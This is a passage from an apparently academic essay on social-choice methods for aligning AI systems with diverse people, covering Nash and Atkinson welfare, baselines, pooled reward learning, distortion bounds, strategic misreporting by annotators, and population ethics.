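Some researchers simply pick the zero point. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024, revised 2026), Zhong, Gao and colleagues train one policy for several "parties", each a person or group with its own comparisons. They fit a separate reward to each party but build all the rewards from a small set of shared components, so that one party's comparisons also improve the estimates for the others. For each possible policy, they calculate the lowest Nash welfare consistent with the data, allowing for estimation error, and pick the policy with the highest result. They prove that the loss compared with the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party, if those comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

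Nash welfare requires positive numbers, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward, large enough to outweigh the most negative value their assumptions allow. They note that the constant cancels from every comparison, that different constants may select different policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

Their own example shows how this can happen if we change one number. Half of the people give three answers rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons show a three-way tie, whereas separate rewards reveal that the middle answer is a compromise. Now suppose the compromise is worth only 0.4 to everyone. With no constant, its Nash welfare is 0.4 and that of the other two answers is 0. With a constant of 1, the compromise scores 1.4 and each of the others scores 1.41. Any constant above 0.8 has this effect. (Zhong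 and colleagues consider only policies that always answer a given prompt in the same way, so tossing a coin between the two extreme answers isn't an option.)

A developer who is unsure how negative rewards can get will choose a large constant to be safe, which makes the system less sensitive to inequality.

Adding the constant also makes the Nash welfare ranking depend on people's units again, because a multiplier on someone's scores leaves the ranking unchanged only if it applies to the whole score, including the constant. With 5 added to all the hours in the running example, B has the higher product, at 196 against A's 189. If the worse-served half answer less consistently, so that their scores are half as large before the developer adds the 5, A has the higher product, at 147 against 133.

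Researchers also add constants when zero does mean having nothing, because otherwise one person with nothing would make the whole product zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that gather apples and adds 5 when it calculates Nash welfare. The size of the constant largely determines how much the result falls when one agent gets nothing. Suppose four agents collect 350 apples each and a fifth collects none. With a constant of 1, the geometric mean is 108 after we subtract the constant again. With 5 it is 146, and with 50 it is 214.

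At a minimum, developers who add a constant could report the range of constants for which their chosen policy stays best. For B at ε = 1, that range ends at 8.5, so a reader can judge whether a plausible zero point lies within it.

### Measuring gains from a baseline

A developer can use a reference policy as a baseline and subtract each person's score under it, instead of adding a constant. This cancels the zero point of each person's scores. If the developer then ranks policies by the product of everyone's gains, changing a person's zero point or unit doesn't change the ranking. The *Karma Economies* paper reports that this product is the only rule that satisfies the standard conditions when people's scales aren't comparable, and that no rule satisfies them without a baseline. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recommends the product for cases such as transport systems whose users value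 their time differently. Its version allows each person's gain to have a different exponent, so some people can count for more than others.

Under this remedy, the developer can't choose ε freely. If people's units aren't comparable, only ε = 1 works. Other values also work when gains share a unit such as money. For that case, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) derives the whole Atkinson family, applied to gains.

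Whoever sets the baseline can still decide the outcome:

| Hours saved under the baseline (better-served half, worse-served half) | Gains under A | Gains under B | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 16 and 4 | 9 and 9 | B |
| 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 1 and 7 | A |
| 12 and 0 | 4 and 4 | −3 and 9 | A (B not allowed) |

In the last row, A's gains are perfectly equal, although half its users still end up with four times as much as the rest. Measuring gains from a baseline that already favours some people protects their advantage. For a language model, the obvious baseline is the model before the current round of training. If that model answers well in English and badly in Amharic, Amharic speakers will probably gain more from any improvement, and the product will count them as better off.

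The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, where the baseline is what people get if negotiations fail. Someone with a good fallback can hold out for more, so a prediction of the bargain should favour them, but that is a poor reason for a chatbot to do so. The baseline also has to be worse for everyone than the options being compared. If A is already in use, the current situation can't be the baseline for a switch to B, because half the users would be worse off.

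### Random choice as the baseline

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a baseline that doesn't depend on an earlier model. When a system chooses between two options, they measure each person's gain over tossing a coin:

gain = (score of option 1 − score of option 2) × (chance of choosing option 1 − ½)

If one tenant scores the plain draft 2 higher than the long one and another scores it 1 lower, and the system picks the plain draft 90% of the time instead of 50%, their expected gains are 0.8 and −0.4.

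To find the best system, they assume that each person's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They can then summarise a system's behaviour as a list of numbers, its "impact", which records how far its choices shift each feature compared with random choice. To calculate a person's average gain, they multiply each number in the list by that person's weight for the feature and add the results. The possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the one with the highest total gain is a linear optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently.

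This fixes the zero point but not the unit, because the total still depends on how large each person's scores are. If the first tenant's choices were four times as noisy, the fitted gap would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the total would favour the long draft. A developer can't easily switch to Nash welfare either, because whenever two people disagree about a single decision, one of them falls below the baseline unless the system picks at random. Everyone may end up above the baseline over many decisions, but this isn't guaranteed.

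Some rules in this framework avoid the unit. One holds a vote on each decision and counts only which option each person prefers, so nobody can gain by exaggerating, but a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues also maximise the total subject to limits on how much any person or group may lose. If the limit is zero, so that nobody may do worse than under random choice, changing someone's unit can't affect whether the limit is met, because that depends only on whether each gain is positive or negative.

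Random choice also isn't a fully neutral baseline, because it depends on the alternatives. Always choosing the plain draft over the long one gives the first tenant a gain of 1. If the alternative were gibberish that the tenant scored 10 points below the plain draft, choosing the plain draft would give a gain of 5. A system tested against terrible alternatives will therefore appear to benefit everyone.

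### Stretching everyone's scores to the same range

Another remedy gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best option a score of 1. This removes differences in both zero point and unit, and gives everyone the same range of influence. Adding up these scores is called relative utilitarianism.

With only A and B on the list, the better-served half score A at 1 and B at 0, and the worse-served half do the reverse, so the models tie no matter how large the original differences were. A third model can break the tie even if nobody would choose it. The table gives the sum for one user from each half.

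| Third model on the list | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Saves nobody any time | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Saves the better-served half 9 hours and the others none | 1.44 | 1 |

A developer could therefore change the winner by adding a bad model to the list. Fixing the list in advance prevents this, but someone still has to choose what goes on it. Stretching also exaggerates weak preferences. A tenant who finds both drafts fine ends up with the same range as one who can't understand the long draft at all.

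### Utilities in a common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what it would take for people's utilities to have a common unit. Their answer is that there must be some standard change to the world that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever the starting point. If φₜ(*x*) is situation *x* after *t* units of this change, then every person's utility *u* must satisfy

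*u*(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

If the change gives every user *t* more hours, utility can be measured in hours saved. The totals for one user from each half are then 20 for A and 18 for B, so A ranks higher. If the change multiplies everyone's hours by e^*t*, utility is the logarithm of hours, and the totals are log 64 for A and log 81 for B, so B ranks higher. Both changes meet the definition, so choosing between the plain average and Nash welfare amounts to choosing a unit. The same construction works for Atkinson's function at any other ε.

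Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons in a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up people's utilities. When people follow expected utility, their theory covers Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare, which differ only in the unit. If preferences are varied enough, every valid total is one of these three or a simple combination of them. This narrows the choice of unit considerably, but they say that choosing among the remaining units takes further economic or moral argument.

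The definition rules out much less when people care only about their own benefit. A change that gives an hour to each user in the better-served half and 20 minutes to each user in the worse-served half also qualifies. It makes an hour for one group "comparable" to 20 minutes for the other, the kind of distortion the developer was trying to remove. The theory is more useful for annotators who all judge the same answers than for users who each have their own tasks.

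Developers could also use a quantity that already has a zero and a unit. Roberts describes doing this with income, by finding the income that would make a person equally well off in some fixed benchmark situation. Any welfare function, including Atkinson's at any ε, can then use the results. For a chatbot, the developer might ask each user how many saved hours an answer is worth. But Caradonna and Raines give a tax example in which adding up money equivalents ranks two reforms in the opposite order from adding up utilities in a common unit. An hour may also be worth much more to someone with two jobs than to a retiree, and estimates in hours won't show the difference.

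## What feedback reveals about how much people gain

Suppose a developer has fixed the zero point and the unit, so that everyone's benefit is measured in hours and everyone judges with the same typical error of one hour. Calculating an EDE still requires a list of each person's benefit, like the 16s and 4s used for model A. Preference datasets seldom contain such a list, because they mostly hold single choices between two answers, with no record of who made them.

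In such a dataset, about 50.3% of users would pick model A over model B, because half gain 7 hours from A and nearly always pick it, while the other half lose 5 hours and nearly always pick B. Choosing A gives these users an average gain of 1 hour. The same 50.3% would appear if every user gained 42 seconds from A, or if 60% gained about 1.6 hours and 40% lost 20, which is an average loss of 7 hours. Collecting more votes would only confirm the 50.3%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general result that nobody can learn even the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ.

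### What pooled training ranks by

Reward models trained on pooled comparisons do produce a ranking, and under idealised conditions it is that of the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random competing answer. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of unlimited comparisons and a separate score *r* for every answer. Training stops where a small change in *r*(*y*) no longer improves the fit, which requires

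Borda(*y*) = average over competitors *z* of 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

The right side rises with *r*(*y*), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

The Borda score depends on how many competitors an answer beats, not by how much. Suppose A and B are two answers and people always pick whichever saves them more time. If these are the only answers, both score 0.5. Adding a third answer that saves the first half of people 10 hours and the second half 3 raises A's score to 0.75 and leaves B's at 0.5. If the third answer instead saves them 8 and 5 hours, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.5, even though the hours that A and B save each person haven't changed. Atkinson welfare functions, at any ε, and the average rank A and B only by what those two answers give people, so a third answer can't affect that ranking.

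This matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. With both extra answers on the list, A and B tie, and a near-copy of either one breaks the tie. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that near-copies share their influence. The developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

Borda scores can also favour a change that makes people worse off on average. In a case adapted from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of people gain 1 hour from a change and 30% lose 20 hours, an average loss of 5.3 hours. The first group picks the change 73% of the time, so it wins just over 51% of all choices even if the others never pick it, and pooled training favours it however much they lose. The paper also shows that, for answers whose features follow a bell curve, pooled training weights people by the variance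 of their choices. Someone who picks an option half the time has a variance of 0.25, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01, so the undecided person counts about 25 times as much. Unlike Atkinson's weights, which are larger for people who have less, these weights are larger for people who care less about the choice.

The paper's own method fits a reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how strongly it agrees with each one. It recovers the ranking given by the average if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In simulations that used personas based on real users and did not assume this symmetry, the method cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still get the 70/30 case wrong, because the differences in that population are not symmetric.

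### Indifferent or divided

A developer who cares about inequality needs more than the average. Take the two answers from Halpern and colleagues' example, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Three different populations would split their votes evenly between a first and a second answer:

| Population | First answer | Second answer | Better at ε = 1 |
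|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 for all | 2 for all | Tie |
| Divided over the second | 2 for all | 3 for half, 1 for half | First (2 against 1.73) |
| Divided over the first | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for all | Second (2 against 1.73) |

The average is 2 in every case, so confusing the cases matters to anyone with a positive ε but not to a utilitarian. A single vote from each person isn't enough to distinguish them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the same ambiguity. An evenly split vote may come from lasting differences between people, from answers such as "no difference" that a forced choice hides, or from both.

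Asking the same person again helps distinguish indifferent people from divided populations. If people compare the same two answers a week later, indifferent people repeat their choice half the time. With a typical error of 1, people in the divided populations repeat it about 61% of the time. The developer needs a record that both choices came from one person, but doesn't need the person's name.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* turns the idea into a theorem. One comparison per person identifies the average preference but not the spread. Two comparisons identify the spread and, more surprisingly, the whole distribution of preferences, from which a developer could calculate any welfare function. The conditions are demanding:

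- Each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with no personal constant added.
- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length.
- The developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.

The condition on length is why one comparison is enough for the average here but not in the 50.3% example. It rules out people who care 20 times as much as others about everything, a kind of inequality the developer may be looking for.

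The condition about personal constants matters just as much. Asking twice distinguishes an indifferent population from a divided one, but it doesn't distinguish the two divided populations in the table. In both, half the people gain 1 by switching from the first answer to the second and half lose 1. To learn which answer is the divisive one, a developer needs to know how much people get from each answer, but comparisons show only the difference. In the theorem, these amounts come from the assumption about the weighted sum.

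Three-way choices have the same strength and limit. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's benefits from a set of answers follow a joint normal distribution, and ask whether choices reveal how those benefits are correlated. Pairwise choices do not, because if all answers have the same average benefit, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations.

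People's choices of the best of three options reveal how the benefits are correlated. Suppose the tenant's options are a long draft, a plain draft and a second plain draft that nearly everyone values the same as the first. If the benefits were unrelated and equally variable, each draft would be chosen a third of the time. Because the benefits of the two plain drafts rise and fall together, the long one is chosen about half the time and each plain one about a quarter. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices determine all the averages and correlations once the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit of the benefit scale.

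They set the zero point by making each person's benefits sum to zero across the answers. Someone who saves 16 hours with every draft then looks the same as someone who saves 4. A developer could avoid this by including "no help" among the options and measuring each answer against it, provided "no help" is worth zero to everyone.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Comparisons might lead to a fairly good policy even if they don't identify the best one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method can fall short by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could reach to the average benefit of the policy the method selects. They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter β. The higher β is, the more consistently people pick what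 is better for them.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

At β = 5, any method may achieve only about 40% of the average benefit available. The loss grows as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

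Ordinary reward learning does worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and grows no faster than β². These bounds assume that training can move the policy any distance from the starting model. Developers usually keep the policy close to that model, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It may even be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently.

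Maximal lotteries reach the limit, with or without the constraint. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the lottery always picks it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery gives each a chance of being picked. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

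The proof that maximal lotteries do this well is short. Write σ(*t*) for 1/(1 + e^−*t*). When a person gets *u* from one answer and *v* from another, the chance that the first wins minus the chance that it loses satisfies

2σ(β(*u* − *v*)) − 1 ≤ 2β(*u*/4 − *ℓv*), where *ℓ* = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The right side is linear in *u* and *v*, so averaging it over people replaces each with its average. Let *W* be the average benefit under the maximal lottery and *W*\* the highest possible average. The lottery doesn't lose on average to any alternative, so *W*/4 − *ℓW*\* can't be negative. Therefore *W*\*/*W* is at most 1/(4*ℓ*), the limit above.

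None of these bounds holds for the EDE. Suppose one answer gives 60% of people a benefit of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives everyone 0.9. At β = 20, the first wins about 53% of comparisons, so both reward learning and the maximal lottery choose it. Choosing it over the second lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.6, a distortion of 1.5 that is well within the limit of 10, but lowers the geometric mean from 0.9 to 0.

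*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) comes closer to a distributional guarantee. Its method still uses one comparison per person, but the system receives each user's group memberships and can vary its answers accordingly. The method guarantees the distortion limit for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

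In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group lost about 7% of what its best single lottery would have given it, rather than the 22% it lost under Nash learning.

If a system like this can distinguish the two halves of model A's users, it could treat one half as A does and the other as B does, saving the first half 16 hours and the second 9. That beats both models at every ε. But the guarantee compares each group only with its own best option, so a group that can't save more than 4 hours counts as perfectly served at 4, even while another group saves 16.

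### Ratings, response times and stated strength

Ratings against fixed thresholds supply some of what comparisons leave out. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If benefits follow a bell curve, the two percentages determine its mean and standard deviation. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares above them. Then

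standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(*z*₁ − *z*₂), and mean = τ₁ + *z*₁ × standard deviation

For example, suppose 84% of people say a model saves them at least 4 hours and 50% say at least 10. The values of *z* are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 6 hours and the mean is 10, the same as for model A. For a bell curve, the Kolm–Pollak EDE is the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. At κ = 0.1, this is 8.2 hours, close to A's true 8.3 and below B's 9. Atkinson's formula fails on the same estimate because the curve puts about 5% of people below zero.

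Two thresholds therefore seem to be enough for a rough inequality-averse objective. But the estimated spread may reflect errors in people's judgment rather than differences in how much they gain. If everyone saved exactly 10 hours but misjudged it by 6, the percentages would be the same. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the method improved reward models on four datasets with many split votes. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so those results can't show whether the estimated spread matches differences between real users.

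Response times are easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. A developer who has both times and choices can recover the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group, which isn't possible from choices alone. Standard datasets don't yet include response times. The method gives only the average, and because it assumes the same boundary for everybody, a developer using it could mistake a hasty person for one with strong views.

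Kaufmann and colleagues train the reward model to score two answers further apart when a person chose between them faster. They compare response times only within groups, such as one person's judgments. In simulations, this method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data, but it still provides no shared unit for comparing different people.

People can also say how strong a preference is. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that one comparison per person identifies the whole distribution if each comparison also records whether the preference exceeds some fixed strength. With a suitable threshold, everyone in the divided populations would report a strong preference and nobody in the indifferent one would. This requires "strong" to mean the same thing to everyone. Many datasets already contain such labels, so using them is probably the easiest way for a developer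 to start.

### Reasons to misreport

When people's reports of how much they gain affect the outcome, they have a reason to misreport. Suppose a developer asks users how many hours a month each model saves them, and releases the model with the higher EDE at ε = 1. If everyone is truthful, the developer releases B. If the half that would save 16 hours with A claim that B saves them only 7, B's EDE drops to 7.9, just below A's 8. The developer then releases A, and those users gain 7 hours a month by lying.

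People can also gain by misreporting under the plain average. The other half can claim that A saves them 1 hour instead of 4, which lowers A's average to 8.5 and gets them B. But an ε above 1 also brings back the incentive to understate one's benefits from every option.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example for maximin. Two people judge two answers:

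| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, truthful | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person 2, truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Person 1, misreporting | 0 | 0.75 |

If everyone reports truthfully, maximin picks the first answer, because its minimum is 0.5. Now suppose person 1 pretends to dislike a feature of the first answer that makes no difference to them. Their reported benefit from that answer falls to zero, the lowest of anyone's, so maximin switches to the second answer and person 1 gets 0.75.

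Sums can be manipulated in the same way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest person can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with *k* people, a method that never rewards misreporting can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best total benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting. With three or more options, a rule that nobody can manipulate must follow one fixed voter, choose from one fixed pair of options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

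Their remedy estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, which exaggeration rarely moves. Because the estimates can be wrong, the method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. If policies can vary each feature independently, people gain less from lying as each person supplies more comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the policy approaches the best average as people and comparisons increase. This holds only if the median approaches the mean, which it doesn't in a lopsided population. In the 70/30 case, the median is a gain of one hour however many people take part, while the mean is a loss of 5.3 hours. The median is even worse for an inequality-averse developer, because using it limits the influence of liars by discounting extreme reports, including those from the people with the most to lose.

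How much this matters depends on who gives the feedback. A paid annotator who labels a few hundred pairs out of a million has little to gain from lying, but an organised group of users who rate answers inside a product might gain a lot.

### Rules that use only rankings

A developer could decide that the strength of people's preferences is too hard to measure and use only the order in which they rank answers. Some already do this in effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they fit the reward. The reward then ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Maximal lotteries also need only the vote shares for each pair.

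Standards for ordinal rules include never ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less, and following the majority on each pair when majorities don't form a cycle. Bradley–Terry training can fail both when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the only feature is length and the tenant's drafts are one, two and three pages long, the reward can rank the longest or the shortest first but never the middle one, even if everyone likes it best. Training can also contradict a unanimous preference that other weights would match, because it fits all comparisons at once and may get one wrong to fit the rest better.

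*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) calculates the smallest corrections to individual answers' scores needed to meet both standards. The corrections exist only for answers in the dataset, so they can't help with new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the uncorrected reward for each comparison it gets wrong. On real data from a deliberation exercise, this version violated the standards about 16% less often than ordinary training.

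Some ordinal rules look averse to inequality. Borda, for example, tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. But the strength of that tendency depends on which answers are on the list, as with the third answer that decided between A and B, so the developer can't set it. Experiments that vary the degree of aversion, such as DeepMind's work on consensus statements, therefore need some measure of how much people agree or benefit.

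Majority voting has no such tendency. If the users who do worse under model A make up 49% of the total instead of half, the majority picks A whether those users save 4 hours with it, 1 hour or none. At ε = 1, A's EDE is 8.1 hours if they save 4 hours, 4.1 if they save 1 and zero if they save none, compared with 9 for B.

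## Populations that change with the system

In all these comparisons, users who save little or nothing stay on the developer's list. In practice, many of them would stop using the system and drop off the list, which would raise the EDE.

The formula for the EDE divides the sum of everyone's *f*(*u*) by the number of people, *n*. If we give every user a twin with the same benefit, the sum and *n* both double and the EDE stays the same. Economists call this property replication invariance. It suits a growing company, and *Fairness through Experimentation* lists it among the Atkinson index's advantages for LinkedIn. But it also means that the EDE, like an average, doesn't depend on how many people there are. At ε = 1, a developer who serves ten people with model B scores 9, which is higher than the 8 scored by a developer who serves a billion people with model A.

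Suppose the half of A's users who save only 4 hours give up on it. Everyone who remains saves 16 hours, so the EDE at ε = 1 doubles from 8 to 16 and A now scores higher than B at every ε, although nobody is better off than before. The more weight the rule gives to the worst-off, the more a developer gains by losing them. Their departure raises A's score by 6 hours at ε = 0, by 9.6 at ε = 2 and by 12 under maximin.

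Now suppose that both halves stay and a third group of the same size joins, whose members each save 6 hours. The EDE falls from 8 hours to the cube root of 16 × 4 × 6, or about 7.3, although nobody has lost anything. A newcomer raises the EDE only by saving more than the current EDE, so the same 6 hours would count as an improvement if the system served its existing users worse, with an EDE below 6 hours.

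Serving the third group raises the EDE if the developer has counted that group all along. If its members used to save 1 hour a month with other software, the EDE was the cube root of 16 × 4 × 1, or 4, before the developer served them, and it is 7.3 afterward.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu, and 1.2 billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose the first 100 million people save 16 hours a month each, and the 1.1 billion who came later save 6 hours each. At ε = 1, the EDE falls from 16 hours to 6.5 as the later users join, while the total time saved each month rises from 1.6 billion hours to 8.2 billion.

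### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a system that its developer keeps retraining on data from current users. In each round, every group changes in size as follows:

users next round = users now × ν(loss) + newcomers

Here ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their average loss rises. The classifier in the malfare example has an error rate of 10% for one group and 40% for the other. If those are also the shares of users who leave each round, and each group gains 1,000 newcomers a round, the first group settles at 10,000 users and the second at 2,500. The average error rate over current users is 16%, but it would be 25% if the groups were the same size. The second group also supplies only a fifth of the data for the next version, so that version will probably serve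 it even worse.

Even a system that starts out fair can become unfair. In one of their examples, two equally large groups share a single setting. One group wants it at −1, the other wants it at 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from what they want. The average loss is lowest at 0, which treats both groups alike. But if one group becomes slightly larger, the setting with the lowest average loss moves toward the one that group wants, more of its members stay, and its lead grows. With the example's retention rule, ν = e^(−loss), the lead at first grows by about 10% a round, and the system eventually fits only one group.

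Inequality aversion can prevent this. If the developer minimises malfare at *q* = 2 (the root mean square of the losses), the best setting moves only a third as far toward the larger group, and the lead shrinks by almost 40% a round. Giving extra weight to poorly served users therefore helps to keep them, but it does nothing for those who have already left, and their departure improves the developer's figures.

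Hashimoto and colleagues use a related objective that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. It ignores every loss below a threshold η and minimises the average of the squared excess above it:

average of max(loss − η, 0)²

This protects any group above a chosen minimum size, whoever its members are. In a simulated classification task, a model trained the ordinary way was accurate for both groups at first, but in most runs its accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds. With the new objective, accuracy held at about 80%. However, people who deliberately submit junk also have high losses, so the method can treat them like a neglected minority.

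Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, rated the system, and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the new objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the other tweets. At those rates, and with a steady flow of newcomers, the group typing African-American English would end up twice as large as it would without the new objective. But nobody left during the study, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from the survey answers. The workers also typed whichever dialect they were assigned, which may not have been their own.

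Common fairness constraints don't reliably keep a group from disappearing. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study constraints such as accepting the same share of each group. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a group whose share of users starts to fall will keep shrinking if the constraint equalises something other than what makes people leave. For example, if applicants leave because a lender misjudges them, equal acceptance rates may not help. An EDE computed from hours saved has the same weakness if users leave because they find the chatbot condescending.

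*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes similar dynamics on a platform that starts with equal numbers of users from two groups, loses the users to whom it recommends nothing, and settles into a stable state in which one group is a small minority. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that when several systems compete for users, training each on the users who choose it leads to overspecialised models. Competition also makes departures harder to interpret, because a developer can't tell from its own data whether people switched to something better or just quit.

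Users who stay with a system aren't necessarily well served by it either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of Keep4o, a campaign by users to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model, points out that large organisations can use contracts and technical resources to protect themselves against changes to a model. Individuals and small organisations usually can't, so their formal freedom to choose doesn't show that anyone considered their interests.

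### Rules that count people

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, such as when a policy leads to a million additional people (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, *Population ethics with thresholds*). *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) shows that, under weak conditions, we can write the value of any outcome as *V*(*n*, EDE), a function of the number of people and their EDE. A developer therefore has to choose *V* as well as ε, and training on the EDE alone means choosing a *V* that ignores *n*.

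That choice has strange results when resources are limited. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, ask how many people should share a fixed stock of goods, and maximising average welfare gives the answer one. A developer who divides a fixed amount of computing time to maximise the EDE would likewise do best with a single user.

The obvious alternative is a total:

*f*(*u*₁) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ)

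At ε = 0, this is the total number of hours saved, so it falls when the 4-hour users leave and rises when the 6-hour group joins. The best-known objection to using a total is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population has a higher total, even though its members have lives barely worth living. In hours saved, 961 users who save one minute each outweigh one user who saves 16 hours. Inequality aversion makes this worse, because small benefits then count for relatively more. At ε = 0.5, only 31 users who save one minute each are needed to outweigh the user who saves 16 hours.

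Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, reply that averages also favour worse lives over better ones in some choices, so avoiding such results shouldn't be a requirement. The conclusion is less repugnant for a chatbot than in Parfit's case, because saving one minute for each of a billion people doesn't leave anybody with a miserable life.

Summing Atkinson's function over users creates a more practical problem. At ε = 2, *f*(*u*) is −1/*u*, which is negative for every user, so the total falls whenever anyone joins, however much they gain. At ε = 1, *f* is log *u*, which is negative for a user who saves half an hour if we measure the benefit in hours, but positive if we measure it in minutes. Dalton's arbitrary constant drops out of the EDE, but it affects comparisons between totals when the number of people changes.

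Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed a class of rules that removes the constant. As Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) set it out in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, the value of an outcome is

[*g*(*u*₁) − *g*(*c*)] + … + [*g*(*u*ₙ) − *g*(*c*)]

where *g* is an increasing function, such as Atkinson's *f*, and *c* is the critical level, the benefit at which adding a person is neither good nor bad. At ε = 1 the sum equals *n* log(EDE/*c*). With a critical level of 3 hours, model A therefore needs 12% more users than B to score as well. The rule also gives a sensible answer about computing time. If hours saved are proportional to computing time, at ε = 2 the developer should keep adding users until each gets twice the critical level.

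A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, but people who benefit by less than that level count against the system. If *c* is 5 hours, A's score rises when its 4-hour users leave. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) gives an example in which the critical level is 30 and well-being below zero means a life not worth living. One person at −30 scores −60, and four people at 10 score −80 in total, so one terrible life ranks above four that are worth living, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

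Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback because of an independence requirement, which extends the separability axiom to changes in population. They imagine a parent who can either help a first child or have a second. The family's well-being would be 6 and 5 in the first case, and 6, 0 and 6 in the second. If we average over everyone who ever lives, and the only other person is Euclid, the first option is better if Euclid's well-being was 4 and the second is better if it was −10. Given a few standard axioms, only a critical-level sum with a positive *c* makes the decision independent of Euclid's well-being and also avoids the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, reach the same class of rules from the requirement that the well-being of the dead not affect today's decisions.

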